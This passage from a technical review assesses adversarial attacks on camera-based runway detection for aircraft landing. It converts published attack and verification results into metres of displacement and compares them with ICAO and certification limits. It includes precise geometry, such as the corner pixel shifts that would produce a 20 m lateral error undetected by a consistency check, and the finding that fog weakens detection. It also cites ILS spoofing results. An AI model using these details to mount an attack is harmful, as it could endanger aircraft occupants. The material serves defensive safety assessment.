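| 300 ft | 25 s | 92% | 20 m |
| 200 ft | 17 s | 82% | 22 m |
| 100 ft | 8 s | 55% | 33 m |
| 50 ft | 4 s | 33% | 55 m |

An intermittent attack can also matter. The time limits for ILS monitors count all periods outside tolerance together, because ICAO wants to protect aircraft from repeated faults as well as long ones. Someone assessing a camera should likewise run the whole sequence of errors through the aircraft model, because the aircraft may not have time to return to the correct path between errors.

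A pilot can remove the error only if they notice it while enough height remains to correct it or go around. ICAO warns that pilots may not recognise a vertical error as they switch from instruments to the view outside.

With the detection standard and camera noise from the previous section, an independent sensor must be accurate to about 5 m sideways at the 95% level to detect a 20 m error reliably. Once the error is detected, the aircraft must stop using the camera or go around.

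### A 20 m sideways error at a height of 60 m

Suppose an attack has made the runway appear 20 m to the right of its true position since early in the approach. The autopilot has followed the false position, so at a height of 60 m the aircraft is 20 m to the right of the centreline, but the camera-based display shows zero deviation. The aircraft is the size of an A320, the runway is 45 m wide, and the error will stay at 20 m until touchdown.

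To cause this error with the example camera, an attack must move the near corners by 171 pixels and the far corners by 38 pixels. If it moves them in those proportions, it creates no mismatch for the test to detect.

The error exceeds the 16 m accuracy figure, so the guidance is degraded. But it is half the 40 m alert limit, so a system that barely met the Category I requirement would not have to issue a warning. A localizer with the same error would have shut down in any category.

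If nobody intervenes, the outer wheels on the right touch down 24.5 m from the centreline, 2 m beyond the edge of a 45 m wide runway. With a random error whose standard deviation is 2 m, those wheels touch down off the runway in about 84% of landings. On a 30 m wide runway, the main wheels on both sides would miss it.

The result depends strongly on when the attack began. If the 20 m shift had appeared suddenly at a height of 60 m, the aircraft would be about 16 m off at the aiming point, and the wheels would be beyond the edge in about 1 landing in 5. A flare lasting another 3 seconds would raise that to about 1 in 3.

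#### In good visibility

The pilots can see the whole runway and have strong evidence that they are off to one side. The angle at which the centreline appears to tilt depends on sideways offset and height:

tilt = arctan(20 ÷ 60) = 18 degrees

At a height of 300 ft, the tilt is already about 12 degrees. A crew who notice the problem there can correct up to about 69 m under the earlier assumptions. If they don't notice it until 200 ft, they can correct about 20 m, which leaves no margin, so a go-around is the safer choice. The attack would then probably cause a late correction or an unnecessary go-around rather than a runway excursion, if the crew are looking outside and trust what they see.

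The pilot of a light aircraft has more time. At 33 m/s (65 knots), the aircraft is about 35 seconds from the aiming point at a height of 60 m, which is ample time to correct a 20 m error. The pilot must correct it, though, because on a 23 m wide runway it would put the middle of the aircraft 8.5 m beyond the edge.

#### In fog

If the visibility is 1,000 m, the threshold comes into view at a height of about 68 m, 19 seconds before the aiming point. The crew can correct about 29 m if they take 3 seconds to recognise the error, but just under 20 m if they take 5 seconds. The approach lights may help them to notice sooner, but a short delay could still mean a go-around instead of a correction.

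Fog also weakens the software's mismatch test. At a height of 60 m, the near corners are 860 m away and visible, but the far corners are 3,860 m away and hidden. The two visible corners give four image coordinates. If inertial sensors supply the orientation, three unknowns remain, which leaves only one spare coordinate for the test. Both near corners are at the same distance, so shifting them sideways by the same number of pixels looks exactly like a displacement of the aircraft. In clear weather, the far corners would expose such a simple shift.

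In the lowest visibility allowed for Category II, an ordinary camera could not see the runway at this height, so the guidance would have to come from another type of sensor. The crew might not see the error until 100 ft, too late to correct it, and would have to go around. In Category III without a decision height, they may have no chance to reject the landing based on what they see.

#### With no pilot

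Without a pilot, the outcome depends on a second source of position, such as satellite navigation or an ILS. An attack on the camera alone leaves such sources available for comparison with the camera's estimate.

Corrected GPS with an accuracy of 1 m would detect the 20 m error easily. A source that only just met the 16 m requirement would raise an alarm in about 1 comparison in 40. Repeating the comparison would add little because, as ICAO notes, satellite errors may provide only a few independent samples over several minutes.

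The warning must also come early enough for an automatic go-around. A Category I satellite approach allows up to 6 seconds between the start of the error and the alert, in which time an aircraft at 60 m would descend to 38 m. For satellite systems designed for automatic landing, ICAO limits the delay for some faults to 2.5 seconds below 200 ft, during which the aircraft descends about 9 m.

If the aircraft has no second source accurate enough to detect the error, it lands with its right-hand wheels at or beyond the runway edge. If the camera also guides the aircraft after touchdown, the aircraft would stay there, because the false centreline is still 20 m to the right.

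## Attack and robustness results reported as image scores

The thresholds above are in metres, but most studies of runway detectors under attack report a score averaged over many images. Some are attack tests, in which researchers look for altered images that make the network fail. Every failure they find is real, although a stronger attack might cause a worse one. Others use formal verification, in which software calculates an upper limit on the network's error for all images in a defined set, such as every version of an image with a small change in brightness. This limit is often far larger than any error the network would make. The worst real error lies between the largest failure found and the calculated limit.

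### A 2024 attack study on LARD

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to resist attacks and tested on LARD images. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared network, each on its own images, and exchange only the updates to the network. Li and colleagues simulated five participants with 2,800 images each. They trained the network on pairs of clean and attacked images, and it normalised the two kinds separately. They do not explain how a system in flight, which cannot know whether an image has been altered, would choose between the two normalisations.

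They applied seven published digital attacks to 2,221 synthetic images and 103 real ones. The scores are average errors, so lower is better.

| Network | Synthetic, clean | Synthetic, attacked | Real, clean | Real, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | – | 52.5% | – | 59.1% |
| With the defence | 19.5% | 21.4% | 26.3% | 29.0% |

The undefended network had an error of 52.5% on attacked synthetic images, but the study does not report its error on clean images. The other networks tested had errors between 22.8% and 29.5% on clean synthetic images. If the undefended network was similar, the attacks roughly doubled its error. Training on pairs of images provided most of the protection. By itself, it reduced the error on attacked synthetic images to 31.6%, while federated learning alone reduced it to 44.2%.

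Training and testing used the same attack methods, so the result shows only that the defended network resists the methods it was trained on. Li and colleagues also do not state how strongly the attacks altered the images, so their result cannot be compared with those of other studies.

The score cannot be converted to metres. It averages the errors in six quantities: distance along the approach, vertical and lateral angle from the aiming point, and the aircraft's heading, pitch and bank. Li and colleagues do not say what the percentages are relative to. If they are relative to the true value and all six quantities have the same error, an error of 21.4% in the 3-degree vertical angle at a height of 60 m is 13 m, more than three times the strictest Category I requirement. The clean score of 19.5% gives 12 m, so the network's ordinary error would be a bigger problem than the attack. But the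 same average could come entirely from errors in bank, with no error in position.

### The lowest possible overlap

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) used formal verification to find the lowest IoU that small image changes could cause. Its method, IBP IoU, later became known as VerifIoU. Existing verification software first calculates an interval for each of the four coordinates of the runway box. The IoU falls whenever an edge of the box moves away from its true place, so the lowest value occurs when every coordinate is at one end of its interval, and the method has to check only 16 combinations of endpoints.

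The test used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavik's domestic airport in clear weather, taken 610 to 2,000 m from the runway and reduced to 256 × 256 pixels. The table shows the share of images for which the method guaranteed an IoU of at least 0.5. Noise and brightness are converted to grey levels, assuming the published values use a scale from 0 to 1 and an image has 256 levels.

| Change to the image | Smallest shown | Middle | Largest shown |
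|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in each pixel | 0.10 levels: 97% | 0.15 levels: 75% | 0.20 levels: 28% |
| Brightness | 1.0 level: 94% | 1.5 levels: 86% | 2.0 levels: 67% |
| Contrast | 1%: 83% | 2%: 59% | 3%: 38% |

These changes are very small, and an ordinary image file cannot store a noise of 0.1 levels. Images without a guarantee may still be safe, because whether an image gets one depends on the calculation as well as the detector. A simpler way of bounding the IoU certified only 25% of the images with the same detector at the smallest noise level in the table.

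Along one simulated approach, the detector was least stable far from the runway. After a brightness change of about half a grey level, the guaranteed IoU in the worst image was 0.34. The paper also reports a 100% pass rate for this brightness change, so the two results must come from different images. On a 45 m wide runway, an IoU of 0.34 could come from a correctly sized box shifted 22 m sideways or from a centred box of the wrong size.

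Low resolution probably explains part of the instability. Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, used known runway corners to calculate the focal length of LARD images as about 3,408 pixels horizontally and 3,507 vertically. One pixel of a full-size image therefore spans about 0.25 m at 860 m. After the reduction to 256 pixels, a 45 m wide runway 2,000 m away is only 8 pixels wide, and each pixel spans nearly 6 m. At that size, a 4-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.34.

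The method's first step produces intervals for the box coordinates, which are more useful than the final score because they are in pixels and keep the direction of the error. If Cohen and colleagues had published these intervals with the distance of each image, an assessor could have calculated a limit in metres for a system that takes its corners from the box.

Many systems use a second network to find the corners, and it may be the weaker part. Cohen and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 verification study of such a network. Their box detector passed on every image with noise of up to 0.0002 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the corner network passed on every image only up to 0.00000001, which is 20,000 times smaller. They suggest using the smaller of the two limits for the whole system. That works if every image passes both tests, but not for lower pass rates, because if 90% of images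 pass each test, as few as 80% may pass both.

### Later work on runway images

Both 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest. Newer work covers other kinds of image change but still reports mostly scores and pass rates.

*LipSSD* (2026) proposes an object detector designed to limit how much its output changes when the image changes, and tests it mainly against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the network. Detector studies often report results as mAP@50, a score computed at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 that rises as a detector finds more objects and draws fewer false boxes.

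A fall in this score does not show what the aircraft would do, and ranking attacks by the score can put a less dangerous attack above a more dangerous one. An attack that hides the runway in every image reduces the score to about zero, but if the system reports the loss, the crew can go around. An attack that moves every box 12 m sideways on a 45 m wide runway leaves an IoU of 0.58, so the score does not change. If the system calculates the aircraft's position from the box, about 1 automatic landing in 100 would exceed the touchdown limit, even with an autopilot as precise as the one in the Boeing 737 tests.

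Verification has also advanced, but only for small networks and narrow tasks. *LipSSD* describes a runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar trained so that software could verify it on 128 × 128 pixel crops from LARD. According to the same paper, such methods do not yet work for large detectors and datasets.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) examines camera movements instead of changes to pixel values. The network in its runway test only detects whether the runway is visible, to help the pilot choose between continuing and going around. The method certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

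An aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 10 cm in 1.4 milliseconds. At a range of 860 m, moving 10 cm sideways shifts the runway threshold by only 0.4 pixels in a full-size LARD image, whereas a 1-degree turn shifts it by about 60. The low rates mean only that the method could not rule out wrong answers for the remaining images, not that the network gives them. Since the network doesn't output a position, its errors are relevant to missed or unnecessary go-arounds, not to displacement.

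*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) adds a safety margin around the detected box. It uses conformal prediction, which chooses a margin large enough for a required success rate based on a separate set of images. This rate applies to new images that resemble that set. An attacker can create images that do not, so the margin measures ordinary uncertainty but does not limit the error an attack can cause.

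### What a search for newer attacks found

Searches of public work up to December 2026 covered digital and physical attacks on runway detection, corner prediction and segmentation (labelling each pixel as runway or background). They found no study that stated an attack's displacement in metres and compared it with the limits for an approach category, though one may exist. Theau and Ducoffe come closest, since they report position errors in metres, but they do not use those limits.

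The searches found physical attacks on other targets. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) concerns patterns placed on or near vehicles seen from the air. In one set of digital tests, the patterns reduced mAP from 34.15% to between 6.38% and 13.50%. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) concerns drones and tests hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during training. Neither study measures error in a runway's estimated position, so their scores can't be used to estimate how far an airliner would be displaced.

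### Starting from a permitted position error

An assessor can also start from a permitted position error and calculate how far the keypoints may move. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, developed at Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing. Their test case is a parked airliner seen from above by a camera, with 23 keypoints on its surface. They mention runway detection only as a possible application.

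The method uses the linear relation between keypoint errors and pose errors. For each direction of movement or rotation, the keypoint errors must satisfy

Σ |mⱼ| × eⱼ ≤ permitted pose error

where eⱼ is the largest error allowed in keypoint coordinate j, and mⱼ is the change in the pose per pixel of error in that coordinate. Adding absolute values covers the worst case, in which all the errors push the pose the same way. The software chooses the largest allowances that meet this condition, then checks whether the network stays within them for a defined set of altered images. The set contains blends of the original image with versions that have added people or vehicles, or small changes in brightness or contrast.

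Giving each keypoint its own allowance makes the method very strict. In a sampling test, 99.9% of the most extreme errors within the allowances led to a permitted pose. But only about 3 in 100,000 permitted pose errors kept every keypoint within its allowance. A real change in pose moves all the keypoints together, and can easily push keypoints past their allowances even when the pose error is permitted.

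*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) removes this restriction. Its software searches for any combination of keypoint errors the network could produce that would exceed the pose limit. If it finds none, the image passes. The table compares the two methods for added objects that do not cover any part of the aircraft. For the last column, the researchers ran the network on 100 random images from each set, and an image passed if all 100 results were acceptable.

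| Permitted error in position / rotation | Original images within the limit | 2024 method | 2026 method | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 20 m / 10° | 200 of 200 | 48–53% | 97–99.5% | 100% |
| 2, 2 and 10 m / 5° | 198 of 200 | 0% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m / 2° | 190 of 200 | 0% | 62–72% | 98–100% |
| 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m / 1° | 97 of 200 | 0% | 5–10% | 89–91% |

The percentages count only images that met the limit before any alteration. Of the original 200 images, 97 met the strictest limit, and the 2026 method passed at most 10 of those, or 5% of the 200. Objects that covered part of the aircraft also lowered the pass rate. For the loosest limit, the rate fell from 95% with one altered image in the set to 52% with four.

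The loosest limit includes 4 m, which is also the strictest vertical requirement for Category I. This does not make the results relevant to that category, because Luo and colleagues let the user choose the limits and do not derive them from landing requirements. A camera on approach also sees a flat runway from much farther away, and the runway is usually represented by four corners instead of 23 keypoints.

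The calculation does transfer to a runway. Suppose that inertial sensors supply the example camera's orientation, and that the estimated vertical deviation from the approach path must be correct to within 4 m. If each corner coordinate has a separate allowance and all the allowances are equal, each is 19 pixels at 860 m from the threshold and 5 pixels at 5,000 m. A true vertical displacement of 4 m moves the near corners by 34 pixels at 860 m and 6 pixels at 5,000 m. Checking each coordinate separately would therefore reject an error that the requirement permits and that a joint check would accept.

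Cohen and colleagues left open how stable a detector must be at each distance. By these figures, a fixed limit in metres requires the corners to be about four times as stable in pixels at 5,000 m as at 860 m. But the Category I figure applies at the lowest height of the approach, so a system may not need to meet it at 5,000 m. The instability that Cohen and colleagues found at long distances may therefore matter less than an equal error in metres close to the runway.

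Unlike the protection levels for runway corners, this kind of verification does not assume that corner faults are rare or independent. If every image in a set passes, no image in that set can cause an excessive position error, even if all the corners move consistently. An attacker can still choose a change outside the set. Luo and colleagues note that their sets do not include camera movement, which occurs throughout an approach.

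The method is also far too slow to use in flight. The 2026 version averaged from 9 seconds to about 4 minutes per image, depending on the test, on a network with an input of only 64 × 64 pixels. If the example runway just fit in a crop of that size, the allowances of 19 and 5 pixels would become 3 and 2 pixels. The 2026 method outputs keypoints in whole pixels, so rounding alone could use up a noticeable part of these smaller allowances.

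### What a study would need to publish

A study can make its results useful for landing assessments by publishing the following, with and without the attack:

- the size and direction of the error at each runway corner, in pixels, and the size of the image used to measure it
- the aircraft's distance from the threshold and its height for each image
- the camera's angle per pixel and the runway's width and length
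- whether the aircraft's orientation comes from the image or from other sensors
- how the error changes from image to image during an approach, and whether the system reports a failure.

Studies that use LARD's synthetic images already have most of the geometry and mainly need to add the corner errors. If a system calculates a position, the simplest option is to report the sideways, vertical and lengthwise errors separately. Studies should also report the strength of the attack so that other researchers can compare results.

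| Study | Attack or change | Reported measure | Range to runway | Convertible to metres? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Seven digital attacks | Average error over six pose quantities | All distances combined | No | Attack strength, separate errors and distances |
| Cohen and colleagues | Small noise, brightness and contrast changes | Lowest possible IoU | 610 to 2,000 m | Only by assuming how the box moves | Direction of the box error, corner positions |
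| *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* | Small camera movements | Share of images certified | LARD approach images | No, the output is only yes or no | A position estimate |
| Luo and colleagues | Added objects, brightness and contrast changes | Share of images certified for a pose limit | None, parked aircraft | Limits already in metres, but not for a landing | Runway geometry, approach limits, camera movement |
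| Luo and Liu | Added objects, brightness and contrast changes | Share of images certified for a joint pose limit | None, parked aircraft | Limits already in metres, but not for a landing | Runway geometry, approach limits, camera movement |

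## Attacks and failures measured as displacement of the aircraft

In a few studies, researchers simulate an aircraft following wrong guidance and report its displacement in metres instead of an image score. The best such data for landing concern radio guidance. Most of the camera data come from aircraft taxiing along a runway, where the same error has different consequences.

### Automatic landings on false ILS signals

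Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, used the flight simulator X-Plane to test automatic landings on false ILS guidance at a mid-sized US airport. In some tests, the false signals turned the course 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 degrees to one side. In others, they changed the 3-degree descent path to an angle between 2.8 and 3.3 degrees. The simulator flew five landings at each setting.

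| Change in course | Touchdown left of the centreline | Touchdown right of the centreline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 17.9 m | 17.3 m |
| 1.0° | 33.9 m | 35.2 m |
| 1.5° | 51.7 m | 52.1 m |

The offset grows almost in proportion to the angle, as it would if the false course pivoted about a point 2,000 m beyond the touchdown point, which is roughly where the localizer antenna stands on a runway about 2,000 m long. The autopilot evidently followed the false course closely. On the 3,000 m runway of the earlier examples, the antenna is farther away, so the same half degree would shift the touchdown by about 25 m.

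Even the smallest offset exceeds the certification limit for automatic landing, which is 16.8 m for an A320-sized aircraft on a 45 m wide runway. At 17.9 m, the outer wheels are 10 cm from the runway edge. At 34 m, all the main wheels are on the grass. The alert limit for a Category I satellite approach is 40 m, which only the largest offset exceeds, so a satellite system with a 35 m error would not have to warn the crew. An ILS localizer shuts down at a much smaller error, but its monitor checks the airport's own beam and may not detect a false signal that reaches the aircraft.

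The vertical results are harder to interpret. With a false descent path of 2.9 degrees, the aircraft landed almost 800 m beyond the safe touchdown zone. This exceeds the 823 m limit, even if the 800 m is measured from the aiming point rather than the end of the zone. But geometry alone would produce a much smaller effect. At a height of 60 m, a 2.9-degree path to the same aiming point is only 2 m below the correct one, and the two meet at the ground. The way the simulator flares the aircraft may explain the difference, so an assessor should not apply the figure to other aircraft.

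Five landings per setting are too few to measure rare outcomes, and the tests did not include a real aircraft or a crew's reactions. Sathaye and colleagues saw no abrupt changes in the readings and argue that pilots and controllers could miss an 18 m offset in poor visibility. A crew who can see the runway have a better chance of noticing the offset earlier in the approach, because the half-degree false course is still about 27 m from the centreline at a height of 60 m. In tests by Smith and colleagues, most pilots abandoned an approach on a false glide slope, but that error was much larger.

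These landings show what a given error would do to a camera-guided aircraft, but not whether an attack on the image could cause that error. With the example camera, an attack would have to move the near runway corners by 154 pixels and the far ones by 34 to create an 18 m sideways error at a height of 60 m. The same geometry applies to vision systems that imitate an ILS. Daedalean's prototype measured sideways deviation as an angle from a point 2,000 m beyond the threshold, so a constant error of half a degree would put the aircraft about 17 m off the centreline at the threshold.

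### A search for failed landings with a camera

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, from the University of Michigan, describes the closest camera equivalent, although the researchers did not attack the images. Falsification is a search for conditions under which a system breaks its requirements. The search covered the last 800 m of a simulated approach to Ann Arbor, without wind, by a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engine aircraft. A neural network roughly located the runway, and conventional image matching then found its corners.

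The researchers wrote five requirements for the final approach, based on FAA material and pilots' experience:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | 1.3 times the stall speed, minus 2.6 m/s or plus 5.1 m/s |
| Sideways speed | up to 1.5 m/s in either direction |
| Descent rate | from level flight to twice the rate for a 3-degree path |
| Sideways position | within 2° of the centreline, measured from 3,048 m past the threshold |
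| Height | a path angle of 2.3° to 3.7°, with 305 m of leeway in the touchdown point |

They compared these requirements with data from two real flights, an airliner landing in New York and a Cessna 172 at Ann Arbor. Both flights violated the forward-speed requirement, and the airliner also violated the height requirement at the very end. They suspect noisy measurements and describe their numbers as rough estimates. A violation in the simulator therefore does not mean the landing was unsafe.

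The position requirements, by contrast, are so loose that an aircraft could meet both of them and miss the runway completely. At the threshold, the lateral limit of 2 degrees, measured from 3,048 m away, allows the aircraft to be up to 106 m to either side of the centreline, and the permitted height ranges from zero to 39 m.

In one set of tests, the search program added errors to the position data that the autopilot received, one quantity at a time. Sideways errors of up to 6.5 m in either direction caused no violation. Neither did height errors of up to 16% of the height above the runway, or about 10 m at 60 m. The program tried only five samples for each size of error, so a longer search might find violations at smaller values.

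Larger sideways errors broke the requirement on sideways speed, because the aircraft swerved to follow a changing position estimate. With a constant error, the aircraft would settle on the false path and its sideways speed would return to almost zero. It could then cross the threshold 50 m from the centreline without breaking any of the five requirements. An assessor who uses this method to judge attacks therefore needs a position requirement based on the width of the runway.

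When the aircraft started on the correct path and flew by camera, the search found no violations. The camera's average error was 0.28 m sideways and 0.69 m vertically. Taking the height from a simulated barometer instead reduced the vertical error to 0.03 m, but a real barometric altimeter is far less accurate than that.

The researchers also started the aircraft up to 10 m away from the path in each direction. The table shows the range of starting positions from which it met all the requirements.

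| Position data | Sideways | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| True position | 6 m on one side to 7 m on the other | 9 m below to 8 m above |
| Camera | 4 m on one side to 6 m on the other | 7 m below to 6 m above |

These starting offsets are real displacements that the system could measure and correct, so they are not equivalent to an induced error of the same size. Most violations again concerned sideways speed or descent rate. In some failed runs, the aircraft oscillated so severely that the runway left the picture and the vision system stopped giving reasonable positions. A strong correction can therefore leave the autopilot without the measurements required to finish it.

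### Newer landing results

Theau and Ducoffe used 100 images from LARD 2.0 to search for the camera roll and image contrast that cause the largest position error in a runway-corner system. They allowed up to 10 degrees of roll and a contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal. Searching for 2 seconds per image raised the median position error above 1,000 m. A system that estimates orientation as well as position should attribute a rolled image to the aircraft's bank and leave the position unchanged.

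Two of Theau and Ducoffe's choices make this figure hard to use in a landing assessment. They recorded an error of 5,000 m whenever the network lost the runway or found fewer than four corners, so the median combines lost runways with false positions. They also counted an image as a failure only if the error exceeded 1,000 m, which is 25 times the Category I horizontal alert limit.

The system was also inaccurate without any disturbance. Across 1,000 unaltered images, the median error was 201 m, and it was still 70 m when the researchers supplied the correct corner positions. Much of this error probably lies along the approach, the direction a single camera measures least accurately. If all 201 m lay along the approach and the aircraft took its height from another instrument, the apparent path would be wrong by about 10 m vertically, which equals the strictest Category I alert limit.

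At less than 2,600 m from the runway, allowing about 15 degrees of roll made 90% of the images fail, while at longer range it took about 30 degrees. Theau and Ducoffe associate 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres, and treat up to 5 degrees as normal. A standard gradient-based attack reached a median error of only about 500 m and did worse than random sampling, so an assessor who relied on it alone would have overestimated the system's robustness.

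All of these errors are in single images. No aircraft followed the false positions, and a filter would probably reject a sudden jump of 1,000 m. Theau and Ducoffe plan to test sequences of images.

*FalconWing* (2025) reports touchdown positions, but for a very small aircraft that flies indoors. In ten simulated landings, the aircraft touched down an average of 0.37 m from the centreline when it flew by camera, about 0.2 m further than the 0.15 m average when the controller had the true position. The tests involved no attack, and an error in metres from a small indoor aircraft does not apply to an airliner, which detects its runway from kilometres away.

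Zhu and colleagues also measured errors without an attack, of up to 40.5 m on simulated approaches, and no aircraft was steered by the estimates. They caution that the longer runs started earlier in the approach, so the error grew because of both the longer time and the more distant view. An assessor therefore can't use these runs to predict how fast the error would grow from a fixed starting point.

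### Following a runway centreline on the ground

The most detailed studies of camera errors in a moving aircraft concern taxiing. Several use TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a controller steers using these estimates.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, half the alignment tolerance of a Category III localizer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) tested this in more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline, with its heading up to 30 degrees off. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m and then had to stay there. The researchers varied the time of day, cloud and rain, and later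 retrained the network on new images.

| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of difficult places | 86% | 0.5% |

Without any attack, the original system missed the requirement in 44.8% of runs. It performed badly in the dim light of early morning, and the aircraft left the runway where another runway crossed it and hid the markings. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow caused network errors, which disappeared when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, it met the requirement in every failed case they repeated, so the network was the cause. Even the best retrained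 version usually strayed several metres at the crossing.

These percentages depend on the starting positions, which were often far from the centreline, so they do not give the failure rate for an aircraft that is already taxiing correctly.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested deliberate changes to the image using adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. A simulated Cessna 208B taxied at 5 m/s and received one image per second, reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. In 400 ordinary runs, it averaged 0.29 m from the centreline after 20 seconds and was never more than about 1 m away. The paper defined failure as being more than 10 m from the centreline.

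| Largest change to any pixel (black = 0, white = 1) | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | never more than 5 m from the centreline |
| 0.027 | no failure found |
| 0.028 | failure after 26 steps |
| 0.035 | failure after 21 steps |
| 0.040 | failure after 11 steps |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. This search found a failure at 0.028 but not at 0.027, though a better search might find one with smaller changes. Random changes of up to 0.035 never moved the aircraft more than 5 m, so a test with random noise would have missed the weakness.

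At 0.035, a disturbance that always pushed the aircraft the same way did not take it off the taxiway, but one that changed direction did. The changing disturbance made the aircraft swing across the centreline and build up enough sideways movement to reach the edge. The displacement therefore depended on the order of the errors as well as their size. When repeated from other starting points, the same sequence took the aircraft to the edge only if it crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes.

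Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) analysed the same network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a second network to generate runway images for any position and heading, then calculated every steering command those images could produce. They found that the aircraft stays within 10 m of the centreline if it starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

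The two results are compatible because they cover different images. The guarantee applies only to images that the second network can generate, and that network was trained on 10,000 undisturbed images of one 200 m stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues leave added noise, other weather and other times of day to future work. The guarantee also relies on a simplified model of steering. The method could not rule out a runway departure for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards.

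Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, estimated the probability that an aircraft guided by TaxiNet would leave a taxiway extending 8 m to either side of the centreline. They recorded how often the network confused one position or heading with another, and used those rates in a simple model of the moving aircraft. On 11,108 images, the network's average error was 1.185 m in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. The position error alone is almost 80% of Boeing's 1.5 m allowance.

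They also added a check that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. The check accepted 82% of the images and reduced the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway. However, the calculation holds only for images that resemble the test set, so it does not cover attacks.

### From taxiing to an approach

Speed is the clearest difference between taxiing and landing. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s can stop within 13 m by braking gently at 1 m/s². An aircraft on approach can't stop, and a go-around takes height and time. A taxiing aircraft covers about 130 m in the 26 steps of the longest sequence in the table above, while an airliner on approach covers that distance in less than 2 seconds.

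A heading error also matters more at high speed. A one-degree error moves a taxiing aircraft sideways at 0.09 m/s, but an aircraft flying at 70 m/s drifts at 1.2 m/s. The movement can also be harder to notice on approach because the angle is smaller. To move 10 m sideways within 55 m, as in the fastest taxiing failure, an aircraft must head about 10 degrees away from the centreline on average. Over the last 860 m of an approach, 0.7 degrees is enough.

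The images also differ. Those taken while taxiing show painted lines a few metres ahead, which are still visible at 8 × 16 pixels. If the full image of the example camera were 16 pixels wide, the runway threshold would cover only a quarter of a pixel at 5,000 m and 1.5 pixels at 860 m. The size of pixel change that defeats the taxiing network therefore can't be used to estimate the change needed to defeat a landing system. A taxiing aircraft is also on the ground, so these studies provide no evidence about vertical errors, for which the approach limits are strictest.

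The taxiing results are more relevant to the landing roll, when an aircraft on the ground follows the same markings. But the roll begins at close to landing speed, where the wheels respond differently, so an assessor would have to repeat the tests at that speed before using the results.

### The results in one table

The table separates displacement of the aircraft from errors in a position estimate. The comparisons for the ILS tests assume an A320-sized aircraft and a 45 m wide runway.

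| Study | Disturbance | Phase | Result | Threshold exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sathaye and colleagues | False ILS course, 0.5° | Automatic landing | Aircraft 17 to 18 m off the centreline | Touchdown limit (16.8 m) |
| Sathaye and colleagues | False ILS course, 1.0° | Automatic landing | Aircraft 34 to 35 m off | Touchdown limit and runway edge |
| Sathaye and colleagues | False ILS course, 1.5° | Automatic landing | Aircraft 52 m off | Touchdown limit, runway edge and Category I alert limit (40 m) |
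| Sathaye and colleagues | False ILS descent path, 2.9° | Automatic landing | Aircraft almost 800 m too far along the runway | Touchdown limit (823 m past the threshold) |
| *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* | Starting position off the path | Final approach | Recovery from offsets of about 4 to 7 m | The study's own speed limits, at larger offsets |
| *FalconWing* | None | Landing of a small indoor aircraft | Aircraft 0.37 m off on average | None |
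| Theau and Ducoffe | Camera roll and contrast | Single approach images | Median estimate error above 1,000 m, including lost runways | The study's own limit (1,000 m) |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | Final approach | Estimate error of 0.8 to 40.5 m | Not comparable, because the error combines all directions |
| Fremont and colleagues | Light, weather and shadows | Taxiing | Requirement missed in 44.8% of runs | Boeing's limit (1.5 m), and the runway edge in 9.1% of runs |
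| Julian and colleagues | Deliberate pixel changes | Taxiing | Aircraft more than 10 m off | Taxiway edge |
| Katz and colleagues | Generated images without added noise | Taxiing | Aircraft within 10 m, guaranteed for most starting positions | None |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Ordinary variation | Single taxiing images | Average estimate error of 1.2 m | None |
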